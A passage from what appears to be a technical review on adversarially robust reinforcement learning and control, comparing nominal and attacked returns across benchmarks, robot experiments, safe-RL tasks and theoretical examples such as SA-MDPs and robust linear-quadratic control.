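where p is uniform over the allowed observations, V(s, ŝ) is the value of acting on ŝ when the true state is s, and a smaller α makes harmful observations more likely. VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the single worst observation that a gradient search can find.

The table gives each method's nominal return and its lowest return under attack, for the median training run.

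| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,917 / −128 | 5,628 / −404 |
| Robust-PPO | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,613 / 2,839 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,082 / 3,504 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2,522 / 1,020 | 3,370 / 1,625 | 5,137 / 3,235 | 5,350 / 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 4,388 / 1,566 | 5,501 / −637 |
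| SAC | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| Robust-SAC | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,790 / 68 |
| SAC-PPO | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,351 / −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

On Hopper, ordinary SAC keeps 93% of its return under the worst attack, so the defences can add little robustness, and they don't reduce nominal return. On Walker2d and Ant, both VALT methods stay within 5% of SAC's nominal return and score far higher than SAC under attack. ATLA-PPO lost 14% of nominal return on HalfCheetah and 3% on Ant, but gained on the other two robots.

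HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, is the exception. Every robust version of SAC lost between 32% and 46% of its nominal return there. Random noise within the same budget cut ordinary SAC's return from 10,985 to 6,411, close to the VALT policies' score with perfect readings. This suggests that the fastest gait depends on precise sensing. But the training procedure may be responsible for part of the loss, because the VALT agents on HalfCheetah collected all their experience through noisy observations, while an even mix of noisy and clean observations generally worked well elsewhere.

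The size of this loss also depends on which ordinary policy is used as the baseline. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS scores 45% below SAC but 2% above PPO. Most earlier work compared its robust policies only with PPO, and that comparison would have shown no loss here.

### Training time, repeated runs and attack strength

A robust agent can also score well because it trained for longer. According to Li and colleagues, the robust Atari agents started from an ordinary DQN trained for 6 million steps, then trained for another 4.5 million. The DQN in the table stopped at 6 million. But the extended paper describes the SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents as officially released models, and Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN for 6 million frames in total, so it is uncertain how much extra training those two methods had.

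Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. A DQN trained with the usual measure of error in its value estimates scored 43,795 on RoadRunner without an attack and zero under attack. If this agent had the same extra training as the robust agents, it is a fairer baseline than the original DQN. Against that baseline, WocaR-DQN's 5% gain disappears, and the gains of RADIAL-DQN and the convex SA-DQN shrink from 11–12% to about 6%. The results also depend on when training stops, because the nominal scores of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN on BankHeist, and of RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner, declined during training.

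Unequal training can also exaggerate a loss. In the off-policy paper, WocaR-PPO scored 26% lower than PPO on HalfCheetah, but it trained for 2 million steps and PPO for 5 million. When Li and colleagues trained the two methods under the same settings, the difference was 6%.

Scores vary between training runs even when the settings are identical. Most published error margins cover only variation between episodes played by one trained policy, not between training runs. Medians over many runs help, but the two MuJoCo comparisons still disagree. Ordinary PPO, with no robust training, scored 4,662 on Walker2d in one and 3,895 in the other, which is 16% lower. WocaR-PPO lost 9% on Walker2d in the first comparison and gained 18% in the second. On Ant, it lost 24% in the first and 2% in the second. A loss of 5% or 10% in a single table is therefore weak evidence that a robust method lowers nominal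 return.

The reported nominal return can also depend on which agent is chosen for the table. Zhang and colleagues' DDPG results are for the agent with the median return under attack among 11 runs, and that agent's nominal return may not be typical.

Attack strength doesn't affect nominal return, but it determines how much protection a policy seems to offer for the nominal return it loses. The attack that left an ordinary Hopper policy with 734 points in Zhang and colleagues' original paper was far from the worst possible. In the later comparison, a learned adversary left a similar policy with 79. Robust-PPO on Walker2d is a more serious case. Its nominal return of 4,323 is above PPO's, and it kept at least 3,967 points against simpler attacks and adversaries trained with PPO. Adversaries trained with SAC reduced it to 281, below the 540 that undefended PPO kept. Without the SAC adversaries,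 the experiment would have suggested that policies on Walker2d could be made robust without losing nominal return.

### Low scores without caution

HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so the VALT policies run at little more than half the speed of ordinary SAC. They may run slower because that is safer when observations could be wrong, or they may never have learned to run faster. Strong attacks during training can prevent learning, as Schott and colleagues warn. This happened in the off-policy work on Ant, where VALT-SOFT's training broke down if every observation carried adversarial noise.

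Venkatesh and colleagues also switched off the worst-case rule in a continuous version of their grid world, where an ordinary agent scored 4.08. One defended agent, which used its past moves to narrow down where it might be, scored 3.67 with the rule. It scored 4.51 when it acted greedily on the same learned values, so its small loss came from the rule. Another agent ignored its past moves and considered every position within ε of the current reading. It scored −0.55 with the rule and only 0.58 when acting greedily. The rule accounts for about a quarter of that agent's loss, and the rest comes from poorly learned values.

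One agent in their CartPole experiment lost nominal return even though it acted greedily when tested. It had used the worst-case rule to collect experience under attack but learned from that experience with the ordinary target. Its return averaged 418 over five runs, while the ordinary agent scored the maximum of 500 in every run.

PPO and SAC policies have no worst-case rule that can be switched off, and the MuJoCo tables list only returns. The tables can therefore show that a robust policy gets a lower return, but not that it is cautious.

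### How often nominal return falls, and by how much

The Atari table and the two MuJoCo tables give 60 comparisons between a robust policy and an ordinary one trained with the same basic algorithm. This count excludes ARPO because it optimises only the worst case. It also excludes newer methods such as CAR-DQN, which lost at most about 2% on any Atari game.

| Tasks and algorithm | Source | Comparisons | Nominal return lower | Lower by more than 5% | Median change | Largest loss |
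|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, DQN | *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* | 16 | 8 | 5 | about 0% | 20% |
| MuJoCo, PPO | Li and colleagues | 12 | 8 | 7 | −6% | 46% |
| MuJoCo, PPO | *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* | 16 | 10 | 6 | −3% | 26% |
| MuJoCo, SAC | *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* | 16 | 9 | 5 | −2% | 46% |

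Nominal return fell in 35 of the 60 comparisons, rose in 21 and stayed the same in four, all in Pong. The median change was a loss of about 2%, smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. Several methods and robots appear more than once, so the comparisons are not independent and these proportions are only a rough guide.

Eight of the losses exceeded 20%. In four of those cases, another robust policy in the same table had a higher return under attack and lost at most about 5%, so protection did not require the larger loss. The other four cases are the robust versions of SAC on HalfCheetah. Every HalfCheetah policy in the two tables that scored more than 2,100 under attack scored 6,100 or less without an attack, while ordinary SAC scored almost 11,000 without an attack.

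## Do robots and vehicles become slower or less capable?

Some robust policies drive more slowly or take longer routes, while others lose skills without becoming more careful. Researchers can rarely distinguish these outcomes by returns alone, so the evidence has to come from experiments that record collisions, speeds or completed tasks. These experiments are less common than benchmark comparisons, and many are small.

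### A cautious rule on an ordinary network

One way to study caution is to leave training alone and change only how the controller picks its action. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method they named CARRL, and Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiments. They trained an ordinary deep Q-network on accurate observations. When the robot runs, CARRL assumes that the true state lies within a distance ε_rob of the observation ŝ and picks the action

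a = argmax over a of Q_l(ŝ, a),

where Q_l(ŝ, a) is a guaranteed lower bound on the network's Q-value for action a at every state within that distance. This is the worst-case rule from the doorway example, with Q-values in place of the table of payoffs.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long on a moving robot, so CARRL calculates the bound as follows:

1. Each input gets a range, from the reading minus ε_rob to the reading plus ε_rob.
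2. CARRL passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. A unit in this network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input could run from a negative number l to a positive number u, CARRL encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l).
3. After the last layer, the lower bound for each action is a linear function of the input, w·s + b. Its minimum over the allowed range is w·ŝ + b − Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|, which takes one line of arithmetic.
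4. The robot takes the action with the highest minimum.

Each input has its own εᵢ, so a designer can allow for error in one sensor while trusting another. In the pedestrian experiments described below, only the measured position of the other agent had a non-zero εᵢ. The calculation also gives an upper limit on the value lost by choosing cautiously, which is the largest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value.

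When ε_rob is zero, CARRL is identical to the ordinary network. Any change in behaviour as ε_rob grows therefore comes from applying the worst-case rule to the same learned values, not from adversarial training or smoothness penalties.

### Avoiding a pedestrian

The simulated robot moves at a constant 1 metre per second and chooses among eleven changes of heading, up to 30 degrees to either side. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.25 for a collision and gets nothing if it never arrives. In the main tests, the other agent moves straight to its own goal without giving way. Both agents are discs, with a radius of half a metre in the published example.

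When an attacker or random noise distorted the other agent's position, a larger ε_rob led to fewer collisions. The average reward also rose until ε_rob reached about 10 centimetres, because the robot reached its goal in episodes that had previously ended in a crash. Past about 20 centimetres, the reward dropped sharply. Lütjens and colleagues found that CARRL reduced the reward only marginally when the readings were accurate and ε_rob was small. Their plotted paths show the robot passing the other agent at a greater distance as ε_rob grows. At 2 metres, the robot turns away and never reaches its goal.

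Neither paper reports the time taken to reach the goal, and the reward is a poor substitute because a robot that makes a wide detour and arrives late still earns 1. The speed is fixed at 1 m/s, so caution can delay the robot only by lengthening its route. Trips could therefore be noticeably longer even though the loss of reward at small ε_rob is slight.

The sharp drop at large ε_rob shows that the robot often stopped reaching the goal. Under the experiment's scoring, trying to reach it earns 1 − 1.25p on average, where p is the chance of a collision on the way, and running away earns zero. Trying is therefore better unless a collision is more than 80% likely.

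Everett and colleagues also compared CARRL with the cruder precaution of treating the other agent as a larger disc. In their two examples, the larger disc gave lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds, so it was more pessimistic. Although they had not designed CARRL for agents that actively try to hit the robot, a larger ε_rob again reduced collisions with such agents because the robot kept further away.

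### Why too much caution backfired

The researchers' main explanation is that the network had not learned accurate values for the states a cautious robot considers or enters. Lütjens and colleagues point out that a large ε_rob makes the rule consider positions far from anything in the training data. Everett and colleagues add that cautious actions can carry the robot into unfamiliar states. An ordinary network learns mostly from ordinary trips, so its values are least reliable when the robot swerves widely to avoid obstacles. Taking a minimum makes this worse, since underestimating the value of a single state can rule out a good action.

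Better training would not remove the problem entirely. Lütjens and colleagues note that, even with perfect Q-values, the robot could stop or run away if every action might lead to a collision. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a term from work on navigation in crowds.

Another possible cause is the definition of the Q-function. Turning away appears to delay the robot only slightly, because a Q-value is calculated as if the robot will return to its ordinary policy at the next step and head for its goal. But at the next step CARRL makes the same calculation and turns away again, so the delay can continue indefinitely.

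Loose bounds are a less likely cause. The bounds do become very loose for large ranges. In one example, the lowest Q-value the researchers found by sampling was 0.3, and the bound was 0.16. But when they used tighter bounds that took longer to compute, the robot chose the same action more than 99% of the time for ε_rob below 0.1, and its performance hardly changed. They also tested the rule on Pong, with an attacker who moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. Because the ball could only move by whole pixels, the program could check every possible position and find the exact minimum. The score still peaked when ε_rob roughly matched the attacker's budget and fell when ε_rob was larger.

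CartPole showed the same pattern. An attack with a budget of 0.075 lowered the ordinary network's score from the maximum of 200 to 105, and CARRL with an ε_rob of 0.1 restored it to 200. Much larger values of ε_rob lowered the score steeply at every attack strength. Moderate caution therefore reduced scores little or not at all in these tasks, and the large losses came from guarding against errors much bigger than the attacker could cause.

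### A robot that follows its operator

Most robust controllers get their robustness from training, which can change much more than the final choice of action. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested the effects on a physical four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network classifies camera images as showing the person's gesture to switch the robot on, the gesture to switch it off, or neither. A second network receives 541 distances from a lidar scanner and chooses one of seven commands: stay still, or drive forward or backward while going straight, left or right.

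Both networks learned by supervised learning, copying labelled examples instead of maximising a reward, so there is no nominal return to compare. They also could not discover a new way of driving to make up for a safety rule, as a reinforcement-learning agent might. The results are evidence about robust training in robots generally, and only indirectly about reinforcement learning.

For the lidar network, the researchers wanted a guarantee that the robot would not drive forward into a nearby object. They wrote this as a safety-domain loss, which training minimises:

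(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σⱼ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x)).

The first term is the average error on n labelled scans, where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for scan xᵢ and yᵢ is the correct command. In the second term, each Dⱼ is a set of possible scans, and zⱼ is the kind of command the network must give for all of them, here any command except the forward ones. Training searches Dⱼ for the scan with the largest error and reduces that error. The weight λ sets how much the safety rule counts relative to the labelled examples. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which each Dⱼ is a small ball around a training example, zⱼ is that example's label, and the first term disappears.

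The researchers proved an upper bound on the finished network's worst error in each set. They tried three increasingly strict safety levels and tested each network in seven scenarios.

| Safety level | Scans that forbid driving forward | Accuracy on training scans | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 |
| 1 | Three adjacent beams at 0.2 m or less, all others at 3 m or less | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 |
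| 2 | One beam at 0.2 m or less, all others at 3 m or less | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 |
| 3 | One beam at 0.2 m or less, all others at 4 m or less | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 |

The level 1 network failed to get around some boxes and along a narrow hallway. The level 2 network also failed to pass through a gate. At level 3, the robot could not follow its operator even in the plain scenario. The ordinary network completed everything, but Lechner and colleagues found an altered scan that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away. The other three networks were provably immune to that attack.

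These failures have more than one cause. The level 3 network got 43% of its own training scans wrong, so it never learned the task. The level 1 network fitted its training scans slightly better than the ordinary network did, but it handled new scans poorly. All the failures at levels 1 and 2 happened while the robot was driving forward, close to the border of the forbidden sets. That fits over-smoothing, in which the network applies a rule about objects 20 centimetres away to objects a little further off. The rule itself may also have kept the robot from passing through tight gaps, because a level 2 network was supposed not to drive forward if a gatepost came within 20 centimetres of the scanner.

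The researchers recorded only whether the robot manoeuvred correctly for the whole scenario, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the robot was too cautious. A robot that stops short of a gate and one that turns the wrong way and hits a box both count as failures, but only the first is cautious.

### A gesture network that lost accuracy without gaining protection

Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network with standard adversarial training, in which each pixel could change by at most one or two brightness levels. They counted the errors that switched the robot on or off without a command. In seven scenarios, the network trained without it made two such errors, as did the network trained with the one-level limit. The network trained with the two-level limit made 18.

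The 18 errors do not appear to come from caution. Seven of them occurred in the two scenarios where the robot was supposed to stay idle, so it must have started up without being told to. A more cautious robot would have stayed off in uncertain cases.

The network lost accuracy without gaining protection against attacks. Its accuracy on new, unaltered images fell from 98.4% to 71.9%. Its accuracy on attacked training images was 32.5%, about what guessing would achieve with three classes, so it had failed to learn from them. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers of the network, which may have left it unable to adapt, and their 2022 follow-up tried larger networks.

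Lechner and colleagues also present a theorem that safety-domain training tends to produce more error outside the safety sets than inside them. Inside the sets, the average error is at most a threshold δ, because training continues until the worst error there is below δ. They derive an average error of at least δ outside the sets by assuming that the training loss is at least δ and that error on new data is at least as large as the training loss, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

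The theorem also compares two regions for a single network, so it does not show that the network makes more errors outside the sets than an ordinary network would, which is the claim that matters for lost performance. To argue that errors gather near the borders, the researchers also assume that training on one input does not affect distant inputs. The pattern of failures on the physical robot is better evidence for this claim than the proof, but it comes from seven scenarios, and the results for level 1 and level 2 differ by only one scenario.

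### Staying within limits under attack

Safe reinforcement learning shows caution more clearly because it counts violations separately from reward. The agent receives a reward for its task and a cost each time it breaks a constraint, and must maximise the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit κ. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies how false observations affect such agents.

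They focus on tasks where breaking the constraint would earn more reward, such as running fast under a speed limit. They prove that in such a task, among policies that carry one extra binary variable, the best has an expected cost of exactly κ, the most the constraint allows. This leaves no margin, so even a small error in the policy's readings can push it over the limit. A policy that has to stay safe under attack must keep some distance from the limit, which reduces its reward.

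This also makes an unusual attack possible, in which false readings raise the agent's reward, for instance by making it exceed the speed limit. Someone monitoring only the reward would see an improvement. In Car-Run, where a simulated car has to drive fast between two boundaries, this attack raised an ordinary safe agent's reward from 561 to 625 and its cost from 0.2 to 184.

Liu and colleagues then trained agents under this attack, gradually increasing its strength so that the agents would not become too conservative early on. The table compares these agents with ordinary safe agents and with agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty. The first number in each cell is the reward without an attack, and the second is the highest average cost under three attacks. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged Ant. In the Circle tasks,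 the robot earns its reward by following a circle larger than the region it may enter.

| Task | Ordinary safe agent | Smoothness penalty | Trained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 534 / 13.8 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79.0 | 339 / 52.4 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 700 / 122.7 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 436 / 126.3 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 29.0 | 600 / 72.8 | 358 / 6.8 |
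| Ant-Circle | 187 / 80.6 | 198 / 82.2 | 123 / 5.7 |

Training under attack lowered the unattacked reward in all six tasks, by 11% to 49%. The median loss in the Atari and MuJoCo comparisons was much smaller, at about 2%. The smoothness penalty preserved most of the reward but gave little or no protection outside Car-Run. No method in the table combined a nearly full reward with a low cost under attack.

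In Car-Run, a version of the smoothness penalty that used the attack designed to maximise cost offered a better compromise. It kept a reward of 552, only 2% below the ordinary agent's, and its cost under attack was at most 3.3. The larger loss of reward therefore came from removing the last few violations. The same approach was unreliable elsewhere. In Ant-Circle, its agents barely moved, so they broke no limits and had a cost of zero, but their reward was only 0.65.

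The results under attack help show how much of the loss came from caution. The car trained under attack earned 498 with accurate readings. The reward-raising attack increased this to 552, close to the ordinary agent's unattacked 561, and still caused almost no violations. The policy had kept a margin below its limits, and the attack used up most of that margin. In Ant-Run, the reward similarly rose from 596 to 679, compared with the ordinary agent's 703.

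In Car-Circle, however, the same attack raised the reward only from 275 to 281, far below the ordinary agent's 447. If the policy had kept only the margin it needed, the attack should have pushed it much closer to the limit. The policy was either more cautious than the attack required or had not learned to circle well. Without an attack, the ordinary agents in the Circle tasks also had average costs of 1.3 to 4.6, which training under attack reduced to below 0.5, so part of the lost reward reflects better behaviour in normal conditions.

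### A slower left turn

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the speed of simulated cars trained to turn left across oncoming traffic without a protected signal. The policy controls acceleration using the car's own speed and heading and the positions and movements of six nearby vehicles. The top speed is 15 metres per second.

Their attacker may alter the observations in at most five time steps of an episode and earns a reward only for causing a crash. The defended agent learns from an even mix of attacked and unattacked experience, and a smoothness constraint applies only to the attacked part. The researchers call this method criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning and shorten it to CARRL, but it is unrelated to the certified rule of the same name.

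Each entry below gives the percentage of successful turns and, for unattacked driving, the average speed. DARRL, an earlier robust method, trains under continuous perturbations.

| Policy | Success, no attack | Speed, no attack | Success at ε = 0.03 | Success at ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 12.97 m/s | 18% | 10% |
| SAC | 89% | 12.81 m/s | 43% | 9% |
| DARRL | 82% | 12.73 m/s | 48% | 35% |
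| Criticality-aware agent | 100% | 10.98 m/s | 96% | 61% |

The criticality-aware agent completed every unattacked turn, but it drove 15% slower than PPO, which adds about 1.4 seconds over 100 metres. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in favour of more cautious driving, and the figures support that description.

But robust training does not always make a car drive more cautiously. DARRL drove almost as fast as the ordinary policies but crashed in 18% of its turns without an attack, while PPO never crashed. The comparison with SAC is less clear because the results of both DARRL and SAC varied by eight or nine percentage points between training runs.

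As with the Turtlebot, slower driving would barely lower the nominal return. At each step, the car receives its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 for a crash, so a slow car receives less per step but for more steps. If the episode ends when the car reaches its lane, the discount factor of 0.99 over at most 30 steps penalizes slowness only mildly. The agent therefore had little incentive to recover the lost speed. A reward that penalized time might have produced a faster policy, perhaps with less protection.

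The attacker's goal also affects how cautious the policy becomes. In the usual zero-sum training, the attacker gains whatever the agent loses, so it is rewarded for making the car slow or uncomfortable as well as for making it crash. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that this suits driving poorly, because a realistic attacker mainly wants to cause dangerous events, while the driver also cares about efficiency and comfort. Wei and colleagues add that zero-sum training can waste attacks on moments that carry no risk, and that defending every moment equally encourages unnecessary caution.

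Recent results on legged robots show more about protection than about lost speed. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) combined adversarial training with an accurate model of a two-legged robot's leg linkages. Adversarial training lengthened the average time before a fall by 14%, to 9.71 seconds. When the researchers added strong random changes to the robot's speed commands, the success rate without adversarial training dropped to 12%. Both tests used difficult conditions, so neither measures how well the robot walks when nothing disturbs it.

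### A robot arm that stopped using colour

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Models with almost equal success in normal conditions can differ more under disturbance. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of such disturbances, CogACT succeeded in 94% of normal simulated tasks and 58% of disturbed ones, while AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% and 50%. These models differ in many ways besides robustness, so the comparison does not show how robust training affects a given model.

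Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) make that comparison for a physical robot arm in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. Their attacker shines a coloured spotlight on the workspace. As a defence, they retrained the SmolVLA model on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. They call this adversarial training, but they sample the alterations at random and never search for the worst one.

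One task was to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, depending on the instruction. In normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained model in 48.8%. About 90% of the retrained model's failures came from grasping the wrong ball. Retraining had randomly changed hues, so an instruction to fetch the red ball could be paired with a ball of any colour. As a result, the model largely ignored colour and did about as well as guessing.

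This is a clear example of over-smoothing. The retrained arm had stopped reacting to a difference that should have changed its action, though it was no slower or more careful. Retraining also added little protection on this task, raising the success rate under the spotlight from 21.3% to 37.5%.

When the researchers stopped altering hue in training but kept the other alterations, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Both figures are higher than the original model's, so resisting this attack did not require the earlier loss. A second model, π0.5, showed the same ordering in normal light, with success rates of 47.5% for the original, 40.0% with altered hue and 51.3% with hue left alone. However, these rates are too close to tell apart with 80 trials each.

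Simulated tests had shown little sign of the problem. After retraining with altered hue, SmolVLA's success rate without an attack went from 81.2% to 79.4% on one set of simulated tasks, from 89.4% to 89.8% on another and from 58.4% to 50.2% on a third. These tasks rarely require a robot to tell identically shaped objects apart by colour. When Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the images, the retrained model's success rate on the second set was 90.5%, while the original model's fell to 10%.

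## Does the control problem itself force a trade-off?

In some control problems, no policy can both collect the full nominal return and give the best possible protection. Experiments cannot establish this, because a better training method might find a policy that earlier methods missed. Watanabe and colleagues' robot arm, for example, recovered its accuracy once they stopped altering hue. A proof covers every policy, but only for problems that satisfy its assumptions.

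### Three states and two actions

In the appendix to their SA-MDP paper, Zhang and colleagues work through their three-state example, in which the adversary may report any state as any other. The states S1, S2 and S3 form a cycle, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns one point for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

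With accurate reports, the best policy is to move when the report is S1 and stay when it is S2 or S3, so the agent never misses a point. An adversary can make every choice wrong by reporting S1 as S2 and both S2 and S3 as S1, so that the agent stays in S1 and moves out of S2 and S3.

The table lists the return from each starting state, in the order S1, S2, S3.

| Policy | Nominal return | Attacked return |
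|---|---|---|
| Move at S1, stay at S2 and S3 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, two ignore the report, so the adversary cannot affect them. The other six stay after some reports and move after others, which lets the adversary trigger the wrong action in every state, and all six earn zero.

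Theorem 3 of the paper follows from the table: some SA-MDPs have a randomised policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state. Here the coin toss earns 50 from S1, where the best deterministic policy earns only 33.7. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, because some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. Under the theorem, a deterministic policy can still do better from some states, and from S2 always staying earns twice as much as the coin toss.

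By Theorem 4, some problems have no policy, even a randomised one, that is best in every state against the strongest adversary. In the example, such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 under attack, because always staying does. It would therefore have to stay whatever the report, since the adversary could exploit any report that sometimes made it move. But always staying earns nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. Both theorems cover policies that respond only to the current report.

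### Which part of the example proves a loss?

Theorem 4 compares attacked returns from different starting states and does not involve nominal return. A designer who knows how often each starting state occurs can settle the conflict by averaging the attacked returns across them. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extended the SA-MDP to several agents and proved that a policy with the highest average worst-case return exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. In the example, if all three starting states are equally likely, that policy is to always stay, and its average worst-case return is 66.7.

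A robust policy may lose no nominal return even when no policy is uniformly best. If the agent always starts in S2, a policy of always staying earns 100 with or without an attack. Theorem 4 still holds for this environment, but protecting against the attack does not reduce nominal return.

The policy in the first row of the table is the only memoryless one with a nominal return of 100 from all three starting states, and it earns zero from all three under attack. Any policy that offers some protection must therefore give up nominal return from at least one starting state.

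The size of the loss depends on what the agent knows. Suppose it always starts in S1 and has no memory. The adversary can report the same state at every step, so the agent stays with the same probability each time. The best probability is about 90%, which earns 61, and no memoryless policy can guarantee more. A policy that guarantees 61 must use this probability whatever state is reported, so its nominal return is also 61, a loss of 39.

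An agent that can count steps avoids this loss by moving once and then staying forever, which earns 100 without using the reports. But memory does not remove the loss when the agent starts in a random state that it does not know. A policy with the full nominal return of 100 must then treat any sequence of reports that could be genuine as genuine. Zhang and colleagues' adversary can therefore limit its return to zero from S1 and S3 and at most 99 from S2, an average of no more than 33. Always staying earns an average of 66.7 with or without the adversary. No policy has both a nominal return of 100 and a guaranteed return of 66.7, so no training method can find one.

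### When the adversary pushes the system

Control engineers have long studied a similar conflict in linear systems, where formulas give the best controllers. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculated how much nominal performance a robust controller gives up. Their adversary disturbs the motion of the system and leaves its sensors alone:

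xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ + δₜ.

Here x is the state, u is the controller's command, w is random noise with variance σ² in each component, and δ is the adversary's push. The controller is given A and B and measures x exactly. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. Nominal cost is the long-run average cost with no adversary, so lower is better.

The comparison covers three kinds of controller. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the nominal cost. An H∞ controller minimises the cost under the worst pushes and does not account for random noise. The adversarially robust controller accounts for both, and penalises the adversary by γ² for each unit of squared push. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor. When γ is infinite, the penalty rules out any push and the robust controller is identical to LQR. A smaller γ produces a more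 robust controller, down to a limit below which no controller can keep the adversary's gains finite.

For sufficiently large γ, the extra nominal cost of the robust controller lies between two bounds:

c · σ² η² / γ⁴ ≤ extra nominal cost ≤ C · σ² / (γ⁴ ν).

The constants c and C depend on other properties of the system. ν measures controllability, meaning how well the commands can move the state in the direction they influence least. η measures how strongly disturbances can move the state under LQR. The upper bound shows that robustness reduces nominal performance only slightly when the commands can move the state well in every direction. When the lower bound is positive, even the best possible robust controller for this problem loses some nominal performance, so the loss is not just a result of imperfect training.

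Near the nominal optimum, the extra nominal cost grows with the square of the difference between the robust controller's settings and LQR's, so a small difference adds very little. That difference shrinks roughly as 1/γ², so the extra cost shrinks roughly as 1/γ⁴.

### One system in numbers

The simplest case has a single number as its state, with A, B, Q, R and σ² all equal to 1. A cart might try to hold its position while random gusts move it. The controller's command is u = −kx, so k is the fraction of the error that it tries to remove at each step. The nominal cost is

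(1 + k²) / (k(2 − k)).

For k up to 1, the worst push is a constant one. With a constant push of 1, the error settles at 1/k and the command at −1, so the cost per step is 1 + 1/k². Putting the controllers from Lee and colleagues' formulas into these two expressions gives the following costs.

| γ² | Fraction corrected, k | Nominal cost | Cost per step of a steady push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
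| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.250 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| 2 (the limit) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

At γ² = 10, the controller reduces the cost of the push by 10% and raises the nominal cost by 0.4%. At the limit, it reduces the cost of the push by 45% and raises the nominal cost by 24%. Most of the nominal loss therefore comes from moving from γ² = 10 to the limit.

The robust controller in this example corrects errors more strongly than LQR does, and its nominal loss comes from the effort it uses to correct harmless random noise. A controller that faces false sensor readings usually has the opposite problem of correcting too weakly, because the adversary can exploit a strong reaction to those readings.

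Weakening the cart's motor shows the effect of controllability. If B is 0.5 instead of 1, the robust controller at γ² = 10 has a nominal cost 6.6% above LQR's. Comparing the two carts at the same γ exaggerates the difference, because the weak cart needs a larger improvement to reach it. The robust controller reduces the weak cart's cost under a steady push by 29%. The same percentage reduction for the strong cart would raise its nominal cost by 5.3%.

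Lee and colleagues also found that the gap between LQR and the robust controller widened as controllability fell in a system with two state variables. In their simulation of a Boeing 747's pitch control, LQR had the lowest cost under ordinary random noise, and the robust controller came close. When the noise also had a slowly varying average, the robust controller did better than LQR, H∞ and a method that mixes the two.

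### Uncertain costs and transitions

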